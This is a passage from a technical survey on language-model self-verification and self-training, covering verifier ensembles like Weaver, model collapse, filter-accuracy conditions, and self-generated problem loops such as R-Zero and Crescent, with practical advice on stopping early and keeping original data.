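| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Picture puzzles, within one answer | 42% | 3% | 4% | 0.0 | 42% |
| Audio model | Sound questions, within one answer | 64% | 24% | 8% | +3.8 | 76% |

Without outside feedback, some models now correct more answers than they make wrong, which the models of 2023 generally failed to do. But the gains are modest, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not improve. The figures for checking within one answer also exclude answers in which the model stated no early conclusion.

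When reasoning models check their answers to mathematics problems, they usually keep them. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. After a model first stated an answer, over 90% of its further checks confirmed that answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. This checking used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

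Checking intermediate steps may be more useful. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that about 85–95% of rechecks only confirm earlier work, and concludes that models check too much. A high confirmation rate is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a perfect checker would confirm 90% of steps if 90% were right. If a solution contains 20 rechecks and 10% of them fix something, checking has corrected two mistakes that could each have made the answer wrong.

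*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how a model's chance of answering correctly changes as it reasons. The experiment cut off the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 about every 1,000 tokens and had the model answer 100 times from each point. The chance of success generally rose, with occasional reversals, in solutions that ended correctly, and stayed low in those that failed. Long reasoning therefore does make progress in the successful cases, although this experiment doesn't separate checking from ordinary problem-solving.

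Kang and colleagues also found that training a model on solutions that repeatedly check their answers mainly improves its first answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct solutions from stronger models, cutting the solutions off at different points, from the first stated answer to the sixth. With the same number of training tokens, training on solutions with six stated answers gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on solutions with one. Better first answers account for 3.75 of those points.

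### Combining many weak verifiers

If a model is poor at judging its own answers, other models can help. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which combines the verdicts of 33 models. Some are language models that judge whether an answer is correct, and others are reward models, trained to score answers according to human preferences.

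Some verifiers are much better than others, so Weaver estimates how reliable each one is from how often they agree. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, and suppose verifier i approves a share aᵢ of the correct answers and bᵢ of the wrong ones. If verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

share that i approves = πaᵢ + (1 − π)bᵢ

share that i and j both approve = πaᵢaⱼ + (1 − π)bᵢbⱼ.

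The shares on the left can be counted without an answer key. With three or more verifiers and an estimate of π, there are enough equations to estimate every a and b. Each approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by aᵢ/bᵢ, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − bᵢ). The weak point is that this method assumes the verifiers are independent. Verifiers that share a mistake also agree often, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

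The researchers sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared several ways of choosing one. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Choice | MATH | GPQA | MMLU, college subjects | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
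| Ten reward models, equal weight | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice (pass@100) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Self-verification was worth nothing here, and a vote was worth about four points. Weaver achieved 82% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" for the shortfall that remains, which is pass@100 minus the accuracy of the chosen answers.)

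Weaver relies on 33 other models and on labels for about 1% of the questions in each test, so it is far from a model correcting itself unaided. The labels matter more than one might expect from so few. Average accuracy was 79.0% when the researchers set the cut-offs for approval without them.

### Where to spend the computation

Majority voting is a sensible place to start because it needs no verifier, but it levels off early. In the Weaver experiments, it stopped improving at 4 to 8 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), while Weaver kept improving up to 512. Most of Weaver's computation goes to running many large verifiers. A 400-million-parameter model trained on Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of its accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for verification. Training this smaller model makes sense for someone with many similar questions.

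Verification is worth the extra computation when the right answer turns up often but isn't the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among its answers will favor the wrong one, and taking more samples won't fix this. If a verifier approves three quarters of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones, 60% of the approved answers are right, and a vote among them succeeds. This works only if the verifier isn't especially likely to approve the most common wrong answer, which is a reason to use a different model for the checking.

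When a model is rarely right, even a good verifier can approve more wrong answers than right ones. If the model is right 2% of the time, the verifier must approve right answers at 49 times the rate it approves wrong ones for half of the approved answers to be correct. A proof checker or a thorough set of program tests can be that selective, and so can looking up a source for some factual questions. But if none of the sampled answers is right, only more samples or a better model will help.

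The effect of revision depends on r, s and the starting accuracy, so revision is harder to recommend without first testing it on questions with known answers. The same questions can also be used to train a classifier that decides which answers to revise. In an exploratory test by Zhang, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers a classifier selected raised it to 86.0%.

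## When is a model's own output good training data?

Choosing among a model's answers takes extra computation on every question. Training the model on the chosen answers takes that computation only once, but the model also learns any mistakes in them and can repeat those mistakes in the next round of training data. Two papers from 2024 started the debate over how much damage this does.

### Model collapse

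In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had written. The models lost quality and variety over the generations, and rare content disappeared first. The researchers called this decline model collapse. Unlike training collapse, it doesn't require the model to exploit a reward.

Sampling alone can remove a rare technique from the training data. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses a certain proof technique, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If it generates 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses the technique. The successor then has no example to learn from, and later generations trained only on its output won't have one either.

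In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) limited the damage by adding each generation's text to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, the human-written texts that use the technique remain in every training set, although they make up a shrinking share of it.

The difference is easy to calculate for the simplest learning problem, estimating an average. Let V be the variance of an estimate made from the original data. If each generation learns only from the output of the one before, the errors add up, and the variance after t generations is tV. If each generation averages all the data collected so far, the variance is

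V (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.65V. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, derive this as a special case of a more general formula. They also point out that an estimate from the original data alone has variance V, which is better still. Keeping the original data therefore limits the harm from unfiltered output, but the output itself adds only noise.

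Learning continues if new real data also arrives in every round. When the model generates at most half of the new data, the variance after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/t, as it would be with real data only. When the model generates 90% of it, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/t^0.2, so 100 rounds reduce it by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 100.

### Why some papers find improvement and others collapse

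Papers reporting collapse have usually used small models, let them write freely, and measured how well they still predicted ordinary text. Papers reporting improvement have usually used stronger models with careful prompts and filters, and measured task scores. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these differences matters by combining strong models with simple, free generation and using both measures.

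The experiments used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It started each text from nothing, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage sampled from the original data. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading. It also shows perplexity on the original data, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 11 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

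| Model | Opening tokens | Score before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Perplexity, before → round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 11.0 → 11.8 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 11.0 → 12.0 |
| 7 billion | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 11.0 → 12.0 |
| 13 billion | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.6 → 10.2 |
| 13 billion | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 9.6 → 10.1 |
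| 13 billion | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 9.6 → 10.1 |

Average scores fell in every round, though only by one or two points in total, a mild form of collapse. Perplexity ended higher in every case. It clearly improved along the way only for the 13-billion-parameter model writing from nothing, where it fell to 9.3 after the first round before rising again.

The training procedure was probably not at fault. Training with the same settings on a billion tokens from OLMo-2's second-stage training data raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3. GPT-4o, asked to compare texts as training data, also preferred the original data to the models' writing, more often in later rounds. When the smaller model wrote from nothing, the original data won 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three.

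Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and the scores. But they measured variety by the average similarity between texts, which would hardly change if only rare content disappeared.

They conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on pipelines in which people "inject external intelligence". Their evidence isn't enough to support this, because they never tested a filter for correctness. They only filtered texts by the model's own perplexity, and only for one round with the smaller model. The average score was 59.9 before training and 59.5 after training without a filter. Keeping the third of the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 59.8, the middle third 59.9 and the highest third 59.5. Two of the three filters seem to have prevented most or all of the loss, although differences this small could be noise. The study is good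 evidence against training on unfiltered text, but it provides little evidence about a model that checks its answers to mathematics problems.

The conclusion may be too broad even for general text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports gains from synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method in which a model writes extra pretraining text without help from a stronger model.

### How good does the filter have to be?

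An imperfect filter can be enough, as Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove for a simple case. A generator labels examples with one of two labels and gets a share e of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share a of the correct labels and a share b of the wrong ones, and a new model trains on those it keeps. With unlimited data, the new model matches the best possible classifier if

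e < 1 / (1 + b/a).

This is the same as (1 − e)a > eb, so the verifier must keep more correct labels than wrong ones. If it keeps more wrong ones, the new model learns the opposite of the truth. Without a filter, training succeeds as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The verifier from the earlier examples (a = 3/4, b = 1/3) raises that limit to 69%.

A positive generation-verification gap instead requires the verifier to approve correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones (a > b). If a model is right 20% of the time, the example verifier raises the accuracy of its approved answers to 36%. The gap is 16 points, but Feng and colleagues' condition is not met because most of the approved answers are still wrong. Conversely, labels that are 60% correct meet that condition without any filter, but the gap is then zero.

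The conditions differ because they are based on different assumptions about the learner. Song and colleagues assume that training reproduces the approved answers, including their mistakes. Feng and colleagues assume a simple classifier that learns one rule from many examples, so the correct examples outweigh scattered mistakes. A language model fine-tuned on worked solutions probably does some of both.

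Feng and colleagues also tested their condition on a harder task. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues (characteristic numbers) of 5-by-5 matrices. Its answer was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it proposed 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices. But the model's own probabilities were a poor guide for selecting training data from these candidates, because the most probable one was that close for only 19.2% of matrices.

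New models trained on up to 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original. Training on perfectly filtered answers nearly doubled accuracy. The new models began to beat the original when the filter kept all the correct answers and about 54% of the wrong ones. At that point, only about a third of the training answers were correct, so the condition seems stricter than necessary when there are many possible answers. Some of the wrong answers were near misses, which may still have been useful for training.

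A better model does not always select better training data. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the summaries it had given the highest probability improved the model. When a fine-tuned Llama-3 model selected the summaries instead, the result was about the same as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries. The researchers attribute the success of self-selection partly to the additional articles, which were new information even though the model had written all the summaries.

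Self-training can improve a model substantially when a reliable filter selects the data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a model on its own solutions to gradually harder addition problems, extending its ability from 10-digit to 100-digit numbers with no apparent levelling off. Addition follows one short procedure at every length, so this success may not carry over to competition mathematics. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reports that keeping only correct solutions stabilised repeated training and raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's pass@1 from 41.9% to 57.6%. It also reports that selection mattered more than the amount of data.

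### Models that write their own problems

The experiments with filters mostly used questions supplied by people or simple programs. In three methods, the model also generates the questions, but the methods differ in where the answers come from.

| Method | Source of the answers | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A program that runs Python code | Three fixed types of task |
| R-Zero | Majority vote among 10 answers | Instructions to write mathematics problems |
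| Crescent | Majority vote among 5 answers | A topic prompt, a separate model that measures similarity, and an instruction-tuned starting model |

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes a short program and an input, and a Python executor runs the program to get the output. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three tasks this makes possible: predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a description and some examples. For a program that reverses a list and drops the last item, the input [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 2]. If the task is to find an input that gives [3, 2], the executor can check any proposed list by running the program on it.

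The executor supplies correct answers from outside the model, but it can't determine whether a problem is worth practising. The same kind of check works outside ordinary programming. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write small simulations of cause and effect as code. Running the code answered questions such as what would have happened if one variable had been different, and training on these answers improved the model's causal reasoning. They tested only one round of generating answers and training on them.

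R-Zero has no executor. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times. If a share q of its answers match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 |q − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems similar to others in the same batch. A problem on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems. The Solver trains on those where three to seven answers agree, with the most common answer as the label.

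This favours problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, but it also favours those on which a vote is least reliable. An ambiguous problem can earn a high reward too, because it makes the answers disagree. The researchers checked 200 problems from each round against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct:

| Round | Majority labels that were correct | Base model's accuracy | Solver's accuracy after all three rounds |
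|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 48.0% | 61.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 63% | 44.0% | 50.5% |

The labels got worse as the problems got harder, though GPT-4o's own errors on harder problems may account for part of the decline. Most labels were still correct in the third round.

After three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6% to 49.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 48.6% to 53.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Two models derived from Llama, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, gained 2 to 3 points. The larger Qwen model made about two thirds of its gain with an untrained Challenger, so training the Challenger to write better problems added only about a third. The smaller Qwen model did not improve on AIME 2025, where leaked questions are less likely to help.

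In a longer test on three Qwen3 models, the 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, the 1.7-billion-parameter model after two and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. The largest model's score then fell from 49.1% to 46.5% in the fourth round, still above where it started. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models take longer to start declining. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores after its first two rounds were nearly equal.

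Crescent, the method in *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), generates problems without a trained Challenger. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write 75,000 math word problems, and had it rewrite one of any two that a separate model found too similar. They then fine-tuned Llama on the answer it gave most often to each problem. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.5% to 63.3% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only from 75.8% to 77.6% when it contained five.

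Most of the first gain therefore came from ability the model already showed when prompted with five examples. Sun and colleagues argue that the gain was mainly a real improvement in reasoning, because GPT-4o classified only 14% of the 453 newly corrected answers as the result of better formatting. That classification identified reasoning errors in the earlier solutions, but it didn't account for the fact that the same model avoided many such errors when given a better prompt.

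Their comparisons that left out steps are more informative because they all used five examples. Accuracy fell to 73.0% without voting, 71.1% without the rewriting of similar problems, and 70.6% without either. All three scores are below the untrained model's, so the same self-written problems did harm or helped slightly depending on how the researchers selected them. As the training set grew, accuracy levelled off between 75,000 and 150,000 problems.

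Some methods add a little outside information to such loops. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written examples to imitate. Ye and colleagues have OpenAI's o4-mini write the problems while an executor supplies the answers. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B in its long-reasoning mode rose from 34.0% to 42.2% on AIME 2024 and from 21.8% to 29.0% on AIME 2025. Its pass@8 on the 2025 exam rose from 39.0% to 49.9%. The gains were similar on both exams, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation. However, because a stronger model wrote the problems, this is not self-improvement in the strict sense.

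### How a mistake can become permanent

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which describes another such method, warns that models can reinforce their own errors without outside grounding. Amin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when a model keeps receiving some outside labels. They study a model that is retrained after every round on all the labels collected so far. A share α of the new labels come from the model's previous version and the rest are correct, but nothing marks which are which.

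Suppose one in 1,000 questions is of a rare type, and the first training set has 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the set contains none of this type, in which case the model has to guess. If it guesses wrong, the labels it later produces repeat the mistake, while labels from outside sources are correct. Ordinary retraining teaches the model whichever answer has more labels. If α, the share of later labels that the model produces, is below one half, the correct labels eventually outnumber the wrong ones. If α is above one half, the wrong labels have at least a 2α − 1 chance of staying in the majority forever, or 50% when α is three quarters.

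Other learning methods avoid this problem. If the developer has kept the previous model, any label that differs from that model's answer must have come from outside. Amin and colleagues use these disagreements to learn the correct rule for any α below 1, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t. In their proof, they ignore how much computation the method needs and assume that the outside labels are never wrong. The method also needs more and more data as α approaches 1, and it fails in a closed loop, where no outside labels arrive.

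The result shows that adding some correct data isn't always enough if the developer treats all labels alike. For language models, it therefore seems sensible to record where each training example came from and give more weight to outside labels that contradict the model. The setting has no verifier, so the result doesn't rule out improvement from a model's own judgement.

### What to do in practice

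Testing the verifier on a small sample with known answers is worthwhile before any training. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to different questions, the standard error of a − b is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to clearly reveal a difference of 40 points but not one of 10. Some experimental evidence supports this advice. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a threshold calculated before training closely tracked the results, though using that threshold to decide whether to train a reasoning model is an inference. Qi and colleagues found that a model can judge mathematics well and still gain little, because it has little room to improve.

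Where code can be run, a proof checked or an answer looked up, these outside checks should take priority over the model's own judgement. The experimental evidence for this is strong. In Qi and colleagues' second round on logic puzzles, for example, correct labels helped far more than the model's own verdicts. If only the model's judgement is available, their results favour using extra computation to judge each solution more times rather than to generate more solutions. A verifier should be chosen by testing it on the generator's actual answers, since Llama-3 failed when used to select Llama-2's summaries.

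Experiments also support keeping the problems varied. In R-Zero, removing the penalty for repetition lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average on mathematics from 49.1% to 45.8%, and Crescent lost more accuracy than that without its rewriting step. Each result comes from a single model. Limiting how many solutions each easy problem contributes is a reasonable extension, but neither experiment tested it.

The case for retaining original data comes from theory and from experiments with models trained over several generations, so applying it to a few rounds of fine-tuning on mathematics is mostly inference. There is some direct evidence that self-written problems work well as preparation for human-labelled ones. Huang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen models on labelled problems after R-Zero. Compared with training on labelled problems alone, the best results were 2.4 points higher for the 4-billion-parameter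 model and 3.7 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. Mixing the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence worked less well. But the smaller model's advantage shrank to 0.6 points when it had first completed all three rounds of R-Zero.

That is also a reason to stop early, and there is good experimental evidence for doing so. Scores fell after one to three rounds in R-Zero, and after hundreds of updates in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training. No fixed number of rounds is safe for every model, and a rising reward or growing agreement is not a reliable signal to continue. To decide when to stop, the developer needs a second set of questions with known answers, separate from the first sample and kept out of training. The developer should also save the model after each round, so the best version can be restored.
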